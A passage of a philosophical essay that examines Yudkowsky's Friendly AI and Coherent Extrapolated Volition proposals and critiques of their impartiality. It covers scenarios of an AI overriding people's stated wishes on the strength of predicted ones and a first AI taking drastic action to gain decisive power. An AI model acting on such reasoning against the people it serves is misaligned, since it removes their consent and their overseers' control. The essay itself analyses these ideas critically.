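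Yudkowsky saw that this rule would invalidate every value, because any value can be traced back to a time when the universe contained only stars and chemicals, and nothing that could make a value valid. His solution was for the AI to judge each part of its philosophy, including the rule, by the philosophy as a whole. He called this renormalization and argued that human philosophers can do no better. He also admitted to being "slightly shaky" on part of the argument and called his conclusion "very tentative".

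### Three layers of the human mind

All this still leaves open where the AI's values should finally come from. Yudkowsky answered in a section called "The Actual Definition of Friendliness", numbered 3.4.4 in the version that Hibbard later cited. He divided each human mind into three layers:

1. The *panhuman* layer contains the complex traits that at least 99% of people share.

2. The *gaussian* layer contains whatever varies by degree, usually along a bell curve, such as levels of ability and the strength of an emotion.

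3. The *personality* layer contains the beliefs and ideas that a particular person has picked up.

Yudkowsky defined programmer independence as basing the AI's values on what is panhuman (shared by everyone) or gaussian (varying around a human average), and taking nothing from the programmer's personality. Because people vary a little even in what they share, the AI would superimpose all of humanity and look for the centre. He expected selfishness to cancel out, since each person favours someone different, and altruism to add up, since it points the same way in everyone. He called the result "normative altruism".

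He defended its fairness with an example in which one child wants a whole candy bar and another wants to split it equally. Giving the first child three quarters would not be a fair compromise, he argued, because the fair division was half each from the start. Likewise, if 95% of humanity thinks equal shares are fair, and each of the remaining 5% thinks it fair to receive the whole Solar System, the 5% should not affect the result. Compromise might settle other matters, but a majority of superimposed humanity would decide the most basic level of fairness.

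Pure selfishness cancels out in the addition, but group loyalty, which is also very widespread, does not. Suppose 80% of people belong to one group and 20% to another, and everyone gives members of their own group twice the weight of outsiders. On average, a member of the larger group gets a weight of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, while a member of the smaller group gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Yudkowsky would presumably say that the AI should discount this favouritism because it conflicts with the demand for reasons. But the fair result would then come from a ranking that places moral equality above loyalty rather than from the addition, and that ranking would itself need a source.

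The majority vote is also hard to reconcile with what he told Leitl a year later, that even two thirds of all sentient beings could be morally mistaken. The two views are compatible if the vote counts people's underlying dispositions rather than their opinions, but it is still unclear why a majority of dispositions should have an authority that a majority of opinions lacks.

### A programmer's taste in novels

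In June 2002, Yudkowsky suggested a rough test of independence. Nobody should be able to look at the AI and tell that one of its programmers enjoyed Terry Pratchett's novels. (*Creating Friendly AI* quotes a long passage from one of them, about a golem that learns it owns itself.) Suppose such a programmer tells the young AI that a good future has plenty of comic fantasy in it. Under the 2001 design, the AI should proceed roughly as follows:

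1. It takes her statement as evidence, and becomes more confident that comic fantasy is part of a good future.

2. It looks for the causes of the statement. When it asks her why, she says that people ought to enjoy themselves, that readers who laugh are kinder to one another, and eventually that she has loved Pratchett since she was twelve.

3. It checks the factual claim. If readers of comic novels are no kinder than readers of tragedies, it drops that reason.

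4. It sorts what remains. The wish for people to enjoy themselves is panhuman. How easily she laughs is gaussian, so the AI replaces her place on the curve with the whole human range. Her love of Pratchett belongs to her personality, and the AI discards it.

5. It rebuilds the judgment from the surviving causes, and concludes that people should be able to have the books they enjoy.

A programmer who hated Pratchett would have led the AI to the same place, which is what independence requires.

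A taste in novels is an easy case because it plays no part in the filtering. But the programmer's strongest taste might be for consistency, so that she thinks anyone who favours their own family has something to explain. The AI would absorb this too, and then use it at steps 4 and 5 to decide which other causes deserve to survive. Yudkowsky had strong tastes of this sort himself, and wrote in the design document that he hated moral relativism "with a fiery vengeance". He hoped that a rich enough network of principles would expose any arbitrary one, because no principle could be its own justification. This defence is reasonable against an isolated quirk, but weaker against a whole outlook whose parts support one another.

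### Whose AI it would be

In the June 2002 exchange, Leitl said that he did not know the details of the design, and he complained that Yudkowsky kept sending people to an unreadable document of more than 800 kilobytes. But his main objection did not depend on the details. Yudkowsky had written that when the subject is humanity's entire future, "ANY personal influence" is undue influence, and that Friendly AI was partly an answer to how a team could avoid it. Leitl replied that creating a seed AI is itself a large and irreversible influence on humanity's future, and that it took some nerve to talk about undue influence while planning to create one. He later said, "If you make it, it's most assuredly yours."

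Yudkowsky answered that helping to create an AI is different from personally influencing its character, since any other sufficiently competent group might have produced exactly the same AI. In the 2001 document, he had distinguished more carefully between what an AI's history depends on and what would have changed the outcome.

To find the square root of 2 by Newton's method, you guess a number x, replace it with the average of x and 2/x, and repeat. Starting from 1, you get 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Starting from 3, you get 1.8333, 1.4621, 1.4150, then 1.4142. Someone had to choose each first guess, but both calculations reach the same answer, so Leitl was wrong to infer ownership from authorship alone. However, a first guess of −1 leads to −1.4142, and someone who wanted the square root of 3 would have used a different formula. Yudkowsky needed the programmers to start close enough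 to the right answer and also to choose the right formula.

Ownership can also mean control, and Yudkowsky had a better reply to that objection. He said that if Leitl turned out to be saner than Yudkowsky, the AI should have no special reason to listen to Yudkowsky, regardless of who had built it. The programmers would serve only as samples of humanity, so one could perhaps call the AI a proxy for humanity but not for them. When Leitl warned against locking in an existing consensus, Yudkowsky replied that the AI would learn the process by which people's views improve, not the views they currently held.

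Yudkowsky also used Leitl's own scepticism to argue against him. Leitl had said that morality is not absolute and that there is no "Single Golden Way to Do It". Yudkowsky asked whether telling an AI this would impose Leitl's personal view on the future or state a truth that held outside Leitl's own moral system. If it was only a personal view, nobody else had a reason to accept it. If it was more than that, people must have some way of recognising good moral arguments, and an AI might learn to recognise them too. This is a good argument against treating all moral teaching as an imposition, but it doesn't show that the 2001 design could distinguish teaching from imposition.

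Even so, Yudkowsky could not meet his own standard. If any personal influence is undue, so is choosing whether and when to launch a superintelligence. He made an exception for influence aimed at avoiding the destruction of intelligent life. Most people would accept that exception in principle, but Leitl also wanted to avoid extinction, and he thought this required regulating research on seed AI. The exception therefore favours whoever is right about the danger, and each man was relying on his own judgment about that.

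### Hibbard on the undefined words

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) pointed out that the institute's recommendations relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without giving rigorous standards for them. He looked for such standards in the longer documents and found none. The programmers, or the AI itself, would therefore decide what the words meant.

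Hibbard also argued that an AI could not separate the three layers until it knew most humans extremely well, which would take superintelligence. Until then it would need other values to guide its learning, and the design left those to the programmers. He expected wealthy organisations to exploit both gaps, which was one of his reasons for wanting regulation.

The first of these criticisms concerns the definition of "valid", which is central to the mechanism. In the Pratchett example, the AI discards the programmer's love of the novels because it is not a valid source of moral conclusions. If her team had defined "valid" to include a lifelong attachment to great literature, the AI would have followed the same steps and kept it.

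Yudkowsky replied the next day that *Creating Friendly AI* was "confessedly incomplete". He said a working theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses and computations that the AI knows how to perform. He agreed that it was alarming not to have the full specification yet, and said he was working on it. As for the early values, he did not think a young AI should act in the world. If it had to, it "might as well do what the programmer says", perhaps with a veto of its own. He also accepted that the theory would be unfinished until it specified how to teach the AI.

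In these answers, Yudkowsky conceded most of what Hibbard said about the design but disputed the conclusions Hibbard drew from it. He argued that no guidelines could force an unwilling team to build a Friendly AI, and that anyone who could give an AI whatever values they chose could also give it values that represented humanity fairly. He thought anyone who tried to give it selfish values would not understand the problem well enough to succeed, and would probably destroy the world by accident.

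The claim about ability is convincing, since someone who can choose any values can choose fair ones, but that person may still choose unfair ones. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone who had mastered the art would use it for something "so small and mean". He may have been right about himself, but many people have understood others' moral feelings very well and used that understanding to exploit them.

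The programmers' early influence might also last longer than Yudkowsky suggested. He warned in the 2001 document that useful reasoning about shapers requires high intelligence, and that an AI's grasp of them might still be "basically useless" when a hard takeoff first became possible. The team might then have to rely on the filter without having seen it work. One of his precautions was to instruct a young AI to slow down and ask for directions, presumably from the programmers, if a takeoff began.

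### Choosing the filter

In 2003, the institute intended its design to be programmer-independent but had not shown that it was. It would have needed either a proof or a trial in which teams with different values built AIs that ended up agreeing, and it had no formal theory on which to base a proof and no AI to test. Yudkowsky proposed a different account of Friendliness in 2004.

The document's only demonstration is a thought experiment about a traffic-control AI. The programmers tell it, one vehicle at a time, that thousands of vehicles should travel at 40 miles per hour. Then they say, with only 0.001% confidence, that the next one should travel at 39. The AI still assigns a higher probability to 40. Yudkowsky called this a tiny amount of programmer independence, but noted that the AI's decision still came entirely from data the programmers had supplied. Their earlier instructions had made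 it slightly independent of the next one.

On some questions, a more complete filter could have removed the influence of the people who chose it. If you propose tossing a coin for the last seat in a lifeboat, you have no influence over who gets the seat, but you have still decided that chance will settle the matter instead of age or need. Similarly, the 2001 design might well have filtered out the programmers' tastes in novels, their party politics and any wish to reward their friends, but it could not have filtered out their decisions to superimpose humans and not other animals, to look for what 99% of people share, and to let a majority settle what is fair.

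Some of these decisions are harmless because nearly everyone would make them. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to start with the belief that altruism is good and rationalisation is bad, and he said it should not matter where this belief came from. He was probably right in this case. But a team just as skilled as his might give animals direct weight and end up with a very different AI. To maintain that all competent teams converge, he would have to call that team incompetent. If the only evidence of incompetence is its disagreement with him, his claim that competent teams converge is true by definition.

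As a more modest fallback, he wrote that the convergence would be sufficient if anything a person could gain or lose from the remaining differences was tiny compared with what everyone gained. This standard is much easier to meet, and it would remove most of the reasons for rival groups to fight over the AI. It is less helpful with people who object to the AI's idea of a good life, because wealth for everyone would not do much to reassure a devout person who thinks that idea is wrong.

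In his reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI must be able to improve morally, as people and societies do, because it would be no fairer for one civilisation to leave a permanent mark on the next billion years than for one individual to do so. By that standard, the filter must also remove assumptions that all the programmers share with their society. These are the hardest to catch, because the AI begins by learning from the programmers, and none of them would think to correct the others.

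## Extrapolating everyone's wishes as a claim to impartiality

The 2001 design started from the programmers' moral opinions and relied on a filter to remove whatever was peculiar to them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI should instead study all living humans and work out what they would want if they were wiser and better informed. The programmers would write only the procedure.

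### How the extrapolation works

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that he knows is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A. Yudkowsky called box B his *volition*, because Fred would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. Giving Fred box A would fulfill his request but wouldn't help him.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to the whole of humanity. The AI models people's minds and predicts what they would want under four conditions:

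1. *If we knew more.* Fred would know which box holds the diamond.

2. *If we thought faster.* Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find an easier way after another week's thought. Yudkowsky let this condition cover thinking more intelligently as well.

3. *If we were more the people we wished we were.* Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Really he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes one day to hate nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI leaves it out of his volition.

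4. *If we had grown up farther together.* People change one another's minds, so the AI has to predict what they would come to want in each other's company. What each would conclude alone in a padded cell is beside the point.

Yudkowsky suggested some rough measures of how far to trust such predictions. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the AI can predict only a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. You would agree with a short-distance result as soon as someone explained it, agree with a medium-distance result only after a long education, and find a long-distance result incomprehensible.

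The AI acts where it finds *coherence*, meaning that many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few people strongly disagree. Unlike a majority vote, this takes the strength of people's wishes into account. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%. Where the AI cannot predict what humanity would choose, it leaves the options open.

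Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to prevent things more readily than it brought them about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can grasp. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, he wanted the AI to call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

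All of this is only the *initial dynamic*, the procedure the programmers write to start the extrapolation. Its most important task is to determine what people would want in its place, which might be a better way of extrapolating, a constitution, a god, or no AI at all. This answers the complaint of partiality better than the 2001 design did, because humanity can in principle reject the programmers' choices, including the choice of CEV.

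Two days after writing the first version, Yudkowsky decided that the rules about agreement and vetoes might trap people in the programmers' first attempt, because they would have to compromise on every change to the procedure. He now thought that a sufficiently strong win should be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely, and that the dynamic should include the rules on coherence only if they did no harm. This makes the programmers' mistakes easier to undo, but it also weakens the protection for minorities. A tenth of humanity might be able to block an act it hates, yet be unable to block a new procedure under which its objections no longer count. Yudkowsky called it "a real possibility" that 80% of extrapolated humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three rights wrong if he wrote down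 ten.

### No larger vote for the programmers

Yudkowsky defended the fairness of CEV mainly in two passages, headed "Avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind" and "Avoid creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic". They contain several arguments that he did not separate. The most basic is about votes:

1. The AI's initial conditions will have a large effect on all of humanity.

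2. The programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else.

3. Programmers who write their own moral principles into the AI take a larger vote.

Conclusion: the programmers should base the AI on everyone's wishes.

The second premise is plausible even if the programmers are brilliant. A surgeon should have more say than her patient in how to operate, but not in whether the patient's life is worth prolonging. The argument rules out programmers imposing their own principles, but it does not show that CEV is the right alternative. An AI that obeyed one person chosen by lot would also give everyone an equal chance, and a team that built no AI would claim no vote at all.

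### Dennis and the deleted name

Yudkowsky imagined an objector called Dennis, who thinks it is only fair that he should own the world outright. Why should a builder take any notice of CEV's idea of fairness and none of his? Yudkowsky's answer appeals to everyone except Dennis:

1. Before the builder reads your advice about whose wishes should count, he deletes your name from it.

2. You therefore cannot get the world for yourself by recommending yourself.

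3. If you cannot have the world, you would rather the builder did not give it to Dennis.

Conclusion: even if you are utterly selfish, you should advise the builder to ignore claims like Dennis's.

Dennis has no reason to accept the first premise, but this is a minor defect, since no argument for fairness will persuade someone who only wants to win. A more serious problem is that deleting names does little to make advice impartial. Dennis can recommend the tallest man born in his home town in a certain year. A builder would recognise that trick, but other advice that favours the adviser is sincere. A devout Catholic may advise the builder to follow the teaching of the Church, and would say the same if she were outside it. In the 1960s the philosopher R. M. Hare considered the extreme case of a Nazi who honestly believes that he too ought to die if he turns out to be Jewish, and whose advice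 is monstrous even though it contains no names.

Yudkowsky complained that people always protested on Dennis's behalf and never on their own, but Christian Rovner, whose questions he printed later in the paper, did object on his own behalf. As a libertarian, Rovner worried that CEV could coerce individuals, and he asked only that people have power over themselves. Yudkowsky replied that an AI serving each person's separate wishes would need permanent rules for how those people may affect one another, and that the programmers would have to get these rules right the first time. He argued that humanity could move from a collective procedure to an individual one but not back. He added that an infant's extrapolated wishes might not include growing up into a human being, and that most people would want to overrule them.

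This is a good reason for caution, but he admitted that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion. So CEV is not neutral between Rovner and his opponents, because it lets the majority decide their dispute, and Rovner thought no majority should have that power.

### Advice for al-Qaeda's programmers

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers wrote an AI. He expected them to destroy everyone by accident, like any other careless team, and thought that well-funded university researchers were far more likely to do it first. But he also turned the question into an argument for CEV. Suppose the programmers keep all of al-Qaeda's morals but are technically brilliant and terrified of ruining the future of Islam. One of them wonders what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence.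 It would be useless to tell him to implement the Qur'an, because he would refuse. They need advice that he would accept and would also want them to follow. The argument then goes like this:

1. I may be making fundamental moral errors that I cannot see.

2. Builders whose morals appall me may be doing so too, and they think the same about me.

3. The best advice for any of us must be general enough to lead a person out of errors he does not know about.

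4. Each side would tell the other to consult the builder's wiser self and, in case even that self was too deeply mistaken, to include the whole world.

5. I should follow the advice that I would give them.

Conclusion: I should extrapolate the whole world.

Yudkowsky noticed that the terrorists would worry at step 4, since only about a quarter of the world is Muslim. He thought they would want the AI to extrapolate as far as a medium distance, where they expect everyone to accept Islam. Beyond that, neither they nor he would know what to recommend.

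Whether a committed believer would accept the argument depends on how he thinks people come to believe. If he is sure that anyone who knew enough and listened honestly would accept Islam, he loses nothing by accepting step 4. Yudkowsky argued that the extrapolation will find any doctrine so self-evident that every open-minded person must follow it. But many religious people think that faith depends on grace or obedience, and that clever people are as likely to reason their way out of it as into it. Such a believer expects extrapolated humanity to reject his religion even if it is true. He doesn't consider faster thinking an improvement, and he may also hold that nobody has the right to put God's law to a vote, even if he would win.

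He might also accept step 1 only in part. A believer can doubt his own reading of scripture without doubting the scripture, and as a precaution he would naturally want an AI that reads it better than he does. Yudkowsky's terrorists have much more general doubts. Yudkowsky suggested that people careful enough to build a working AI might also be morally careful, but he offered this as a postulate, and many careful engineers have served governments whose doctrines they never questioned.

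Some of Yudkowsky's readers rejected step 5. They compared the argument to John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a device for choosing fair principles by imagining that you do not know who you will be in the society they govern. They objected that no such veil exists. They would certainly prefer al-Qaeda's programmers to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, because al-Qaeda would otherwise pick a group of fanatics. But they were happy to use their own judgment to pick a group better than humanity as a whole. Similarly, a sober person can tell a friend who has been drinking not to drive, and still drive home himself.

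The reply is that a builder can feel sure of his moral judgment even when it is faulty, just as drunk people often feel sober. Rawls's choosers only pretend not to know who they are, but a builder really does not know which of his moral beliefs are mistaken. I think this uncertainty rescues much of the argument, because it gives him a strong reason to let someone check his judgment. But he should ask someone whose judgment is clearly sound, and he has no particular reason to ask everyone.

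### Weighting the wise and extrapolating only the team

Samantha Atkins, another of Yudkowsky's questioners, suggested something like this. The best vision of the future might belong to a rare individual or a small group, and most people might come to share it once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky answered that what people would want once they were wise enough is what CEV tries to predict. He also had an argument against giving the wise more weight from the start:

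1. An AI that gives wise people more weight needs a test of wisdom.

2. It would be foolish to let people certify their own wisdom.

3. If the programmers supply the test, they are choosing humanity's leaders, which is "taking over the world by proxy".

4. If extrapolated humanity supplies the test, the AI has already consulted everyone.

Conclusion: the AI should start with everyone.

The third premise is reasonable, but it also applies to CEV. The programmers wrote its four conditions, which amount to a test of wisdom because they presuppose that a better-informed, quicker and more sociable version of you has better judgment than you do. Yudkowsky could reply that the AI will drop any condition people would not want, but it has to consult some version of them to find out, and the programmers choose which version it consults first. The conditions are still much less partial than a test of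 wisdom could be. "Knew more" favours no creed or party by name, and nearly everyone already prefers to act on accurate information.

The rules for coherence also bring back some weighting, because a wish counts for more if the person holds it with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. A zealot may therefore outweigh a doubter. The extrapolation might make the zealot less certain, but nobody can know in advance whether it would.

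Some readers wanted to drop the requirement to include everyone. One suggestion was to extrapolate the winners of the Nobel Prizes in science, on the grounds that scanning billions of brains might be impractical, that a small and similar group would agree more, and that losing a vote matters little next to the joy and suffering at stake. Others pointed out that the prizes reward research, not character. A more radical suggestion was to extrapolate only the AI team:

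1. Your own extrapolated wishes include exactly as much concern for other people as you would want on reflection.

2. Judged by your values, an AI based on you alone is therefore at least as good as one based on a group.

3. A small team with similar values is also more likely to produce a coherent result.

Conclusion: the team should extrapolate itself, and rely on its own concern for others to protect everyone else.

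An opponent of CEV liked the plan to extrapolate only the team's wishes but noticed a tension in it. If the team's extrapolated wishes would closely match humanity's, extrapolating only the team's is no safer. If it is safer, that must be because the team would overrule some of what humanity wants, and people outside the team would then have its goodwill instead of a share in the decision. Any other team, including al-Qaeda's, could make the same argument for extrapolating its own wishes. The claim that the plan is safer only if the team overrules some of humanity's wishes is close to true by definition, so it shows only that the team may have to give something up to include everyone. Yudkowsky seems to have accepted this. He said that he had his own moral philosophy, under which humanity's extrapolated wishes might not matter, and that implementing CEV was "just my attempt not to be a jerk".

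### Who counts as everyone

In CEV, "everyone" means all the humans alive when the AI starts. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) argues that no such choice is neutral. Society has no single collective view for an AI to discover, because the result depends on whose views count (standing), how the AI finds them out (measurement) and how it combines them (aggregation). Designers must settle all three beforehand and cannot leave them to the AI, because even a vote on who can vote needs an initial set of voters. American women, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

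Yudkowsky thought the extrapolated majority could extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round. But if it decides not to, they stay excluded, even though an AI that counted them from the start might have kept them in. Baum raises a similar worry about future generations, who could vastly outnumber the living and whose interests the living tend to discount. CEV would protect future generations only if living people would, on reflection, want to protect them.

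Yudkowsky later defended the boundary in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on a website that explains ideas about AI alignment. He gave three main reasons for leaving out other mammals:

1. If humans ought to care about mammals, humans' extrapolated wishes will protect them anyway, and if not, including them would make a mistake permanent.

2. Extrapolated animals might want terrible things.

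3. Animals do not sponsor the project, and they will not get angry with people who seem to be taking over the world.

He acknowledged that the first two reasons would equally justify a team in extrapolating only itself. That leaves the third reason, keeping the peace. Extrapolating all living humans is a *Schelling point*, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out.

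But this reason does not cover small children, or tribes who have never heard of AI, because they cannot oppose the project either. Yudkowsky included them partly because ignoring powerless living people seemed like something a jerk would do, and partly because they will be present in the future the AI shapes. The second reason also applies to chimpanzees. Giving equal weight to all living humans is a contested moral view, though it may well be easier to agree on than any rival. People who give animals or the unborn a direct claim have good reason to reject it.

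Equal weight also leaves the method of combining wishes open, and a bad method can be disastrous. The Arbital entry had recommended a bargaining model that Bostrom proposed, in which each party has a random chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. In a note of 2023, Yudkowsky accepted a criticism of it by Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If bargaining fails, the other 99% can expect

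0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

which is slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to let the 1% have every resource in the universe in exchange for not creating hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator, and said that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem was not smart enough to implement CEV, potentially including himself.

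### Removing the motive to fight

Yudkowsky's other main argument for including everyone was that it might prevent a struggle over the AI:

1. If an AI will carry its builders' values, every faction has a reason to build it first or to stop the others.

2. If every careful project would extrapolate the whole of humanity, a faction gains little by winning.

Conclusion: careful builders should extrapolate the whole of humanity.

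He was unsure how far this would work. He set aside the projects run by people like Dennis and those with no fear of their own errors. He said he did not know whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over, and that he knew of at most one project with enough moral caution to qualify. The projects he set aside are also the ones most likely to fight.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky illustrated the argument with two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and both would hate a compromise figure, but they could agree to have the AI work out the answer from the evidence. People with different morals might similarly agree on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), especially before anyone knows what it will recommend. However, the physicists already agree that there is one correct mass and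 roughly what would count as evidence for it. Yudkowsky conceded that people probably do not all share the same underlying moral questions, so some may expect to lose.

A reader's comment on the same page shows a conflict between peace and equality. If the aim is to avoid a fight, the commenter argued, each person should get enough influence to have no incentive to defect. Equal weight gives researchers, investors and regulators an incentive to defect, because they would lose most of the influence they have. In 2004, a team of ten people would have held one six-hundred-millionth of the total weight. Yudkowsky thought that was fair, but a powerful government offered influence in proportion to its population might prefer to risk a fight.

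Factions could also fight over the inputs. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) lists CEV among the approaches open to such manipulation. CEV has some protection against propaganda, because people who knew more would see through much of it, but less against a regime that kills its opponents before launch, because the AI counts only people who are alive.

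### "Still a decision"

Yudkowsky acknowledged that the programmers would still have influence under CEV. He wrote that their choice of method would make a difference even if they based the AI on all of humanity, and that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". Different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He was content with this as long as people ended up with a good place to live.

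He added that a bird chirping at the programmers' window might also change the fate of humanity. That is true, but the bird's effect is unpredictable, while programmers who count humans and leave out chimpanzees have a fairly good idea of who will benefit. He was more persuasive in arguing that programmers who can't avoid having influence still shouldn't abuse it, since people with an absurd job can still try to do it fairly.

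Robin Hanson pressed Yudkowsky on this in December 2008, when the two debated AI on their shared blog. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that "the good guys" do not directly impress their personal values on a Friendly AI. Instead, they have it superimpose the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species (the views people would hold once their principles and judgments fitted together) and then replace its own code with whatever has the most coherent support. He said he was a strong individualist and hoped a superintelligence would set up better rules and fade into the background, but that he was barred from programming this hope into it. He thought it unfair to call such a project a declaration of total war on humanity.

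Hanson replied that "even very meta loves are loves". An AI that does what a fair procedure chooses still carries out its builder's preference for that procedure. He said many people would not be grateful for such an AI and would see the attempt to create it as an act of war.

Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who splits a pie into three equal shares. Doing so shows that the person values fairness, but it is not morally equivalent to taking the whole pie. The comparison is a good answer to the charge that CEV is just another way of imposing a personal taste. It is weaker where people disagree about who should get a share, and it does not address Hanson's remark about war, which concerns people who never agreed to let Yudkowsky do the dividing.

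On 15 December, in *Not Taking Over the World*, Yudkowsky asked Hanson how he would use unlimited power without taking over the world. He argued that doing nothing would also be a choice, and that anyone who leaves the decision to others is responsible for the consequences. Hanson said he would think very carefully and take advice. He also said that he had no objection to Yudkowsky's plans for such power, only to the attention that an unlikely scenario was getting. But he maintained his point about war, adding that if he seized such power himself to keep it from someone worse, he would accept that others might regard this as an act of war.

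### A target for the second AI

In 2004, Yudkowsky presented CEV as what the first Friendly AI should do. On Arbital he no longer thought anyone should attempt it first, because CEV is a strange, self-referential goal and even terms like "know more" are hard to specify. He also thought an AI pursuing an open-ended mission on its own is harder to make safe than one with a limited task. If human-level AI was 20 years away or less, he thought it wiser to start with an AI that performs some fairly simple act to remove the immediate danger. Everyone on the project, and perhaps people outside it, could agree in advance to make CEV the goal of the second AI.

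He also proposed a safeguard in case most people turned out, on reflection, to be willing to create artificial people and hurt them. The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes, then extrapolate those of the project's contributors, weighted by their contributions, and let the extrapolated contributors accept or reject the first result. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people that would act with no concern for others if they had unchecked power. If they rejected that result too, the AI would shut down safely.

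Yudkowsky argued that fairness does not oblige people to run something they would regret having built. This is reasonable, since a right to refuse is much weaker than a right to command, but it gives contributors a larger vote than anyone else, and gives more of a vote to those who contribute more. If contribution were measured by money alone, the $7,000 donor whom Emerson thanked in 2004 would have had 700 times the say of someone who gave $10.

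The change of order matters more for the dispute about partiality. CEV was supposed to make the builders' values irrelevant when one team gained decisive power. Under the later plan, the team uses its first AI to do something drastic enough to remove the danger from everyone else's AIs, and it chooses that act by its own judgment. The team builds the AI that takes everyone's wishes into account only afterwards.

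## Predicted agreement and actual consent

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Predicting that people would agree is different from asking their permission, and the difference appears in the example Yudkowsky used to introduce CEV.

### Fred's protest

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this could advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, destroy box A, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let Fred make his own mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Most of these would probably get Fred his diamond, but they treat him very differently. If the helper gives advice or opens the boxes, Fred still makes the choice. If the helper destroys box A, the helper makes the choice for him,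 and if the helper moves the diamond, Fred never learns that he was wrong.

Yudkowsky thought that if Fred hears the argument for box B and still disagrees, that "settles it" between humans. In his view, a friend should not act on Fred's predicted wishes beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He allowed exceptions, such as parents and children. He held this view because humans are too unreliable at working out what other people would want, and because evolution has left them too eager to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good".

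Yudkowsky then exempted the AI, writing that different precautions apply because "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies." In his example, a hunter-gatherer named Fred makes a dangerous wish. The genie tries to explain the danger, but Fred indignantly tells it to stop answering back and follow orders, and the genie grants the wish. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between giving Fred such a genie and shooting him.

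This is persuasive, but the example doesn't support everything CEV requires. A genie that refuses a wish leaves Fred as he was, while one that overrules him and does something else is using power over him. A pharmacist may refuse to sell you a harmful medicine, but may not force you to take a better one. An AI that only refused dangerous requests would be much easier to defend than one that set the background rules everybody lives under.

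Yudkowsky's two reasons for the human rule, unreliability and meddling, also omit Fred's right to decide. If they were the only reasons, a friend who had been right about Fred a thousand times in a row could start ignoring his protests. Most people would say that Fred still gets to decide about his own boxes. Exempting the AI makes sense if the rule is only a precaution against error, but not if it also protects that right.

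Yudkowsky gave people's present decisions some weight. If Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty, the AI should treat his volition as muddled and be less ready to act on it. Yudkowsky also expected people's decisions to match their volitions more closely as they matured, until direct voting could replace prediction. But the AI's extrapolation would determine when people were ready, and rulers have often postponed self-government by saying that their subjects were not ready for it.

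CEV also has a more ambitious answer. The AI checks whether people want it to extrapolate their wishes at all, and if they don't, it replaces itself with something they do want or shuts down. Yudkowsky even covered the case in which people would object to being predicted by a machine without an immortal soul. This is much better than ignoring the objection. But the AI would still be relying on a predicted answer, so a woman who doesn't want a machine to model her mind would get her way only after it had done so.

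### Rovner and the one-way hatch

Christian Rovner raised a danger with Yudkowsky that came from Yudkowsky's own paper. In this scenario, only 20% of people would care about fairness even on reflection. The other 80% are selfish and won't vote for anything that hurts themselves. But because it wouldn't hurt them, they might pass a rule letting people do whatever they like with their own computing power, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. They might also rewrite the procedure to exclude the 20%, which would be 1.2 billion people in a population of six billion.

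The excluded 20% have not consented even hypothetically, since the AI predicts that they would say no after full reflection. It can still go ahead because CEV requires broad agreement, not unanimity. Yudkowsky also expected some forecasts to be more reliable for the population than for any individual. The AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something, and still be unsure whether a particular person would. Such a forecast may be a good basis for policy, as an opinion poll can be, but a poll showing that 80% of people would donate a kidney does not allow a surgeon to take one from a particular man without his consent.

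When Rovner asked only for people to have power over themselves, Yudkowsky replied that this already meant choosing an individual procedure. Rovner protested that libertarianism is about not imposing your will on others, and Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind.

Yudkowsky was right that the programmers have no neutral starting point, since somebody has to choose between a collective procedure and an individual one. But that does not make the two equally intrusive. People who lose out under the collective procedure may lose power over their own lives, whereas Rovner's individual rule takes away the losers' power over other people.

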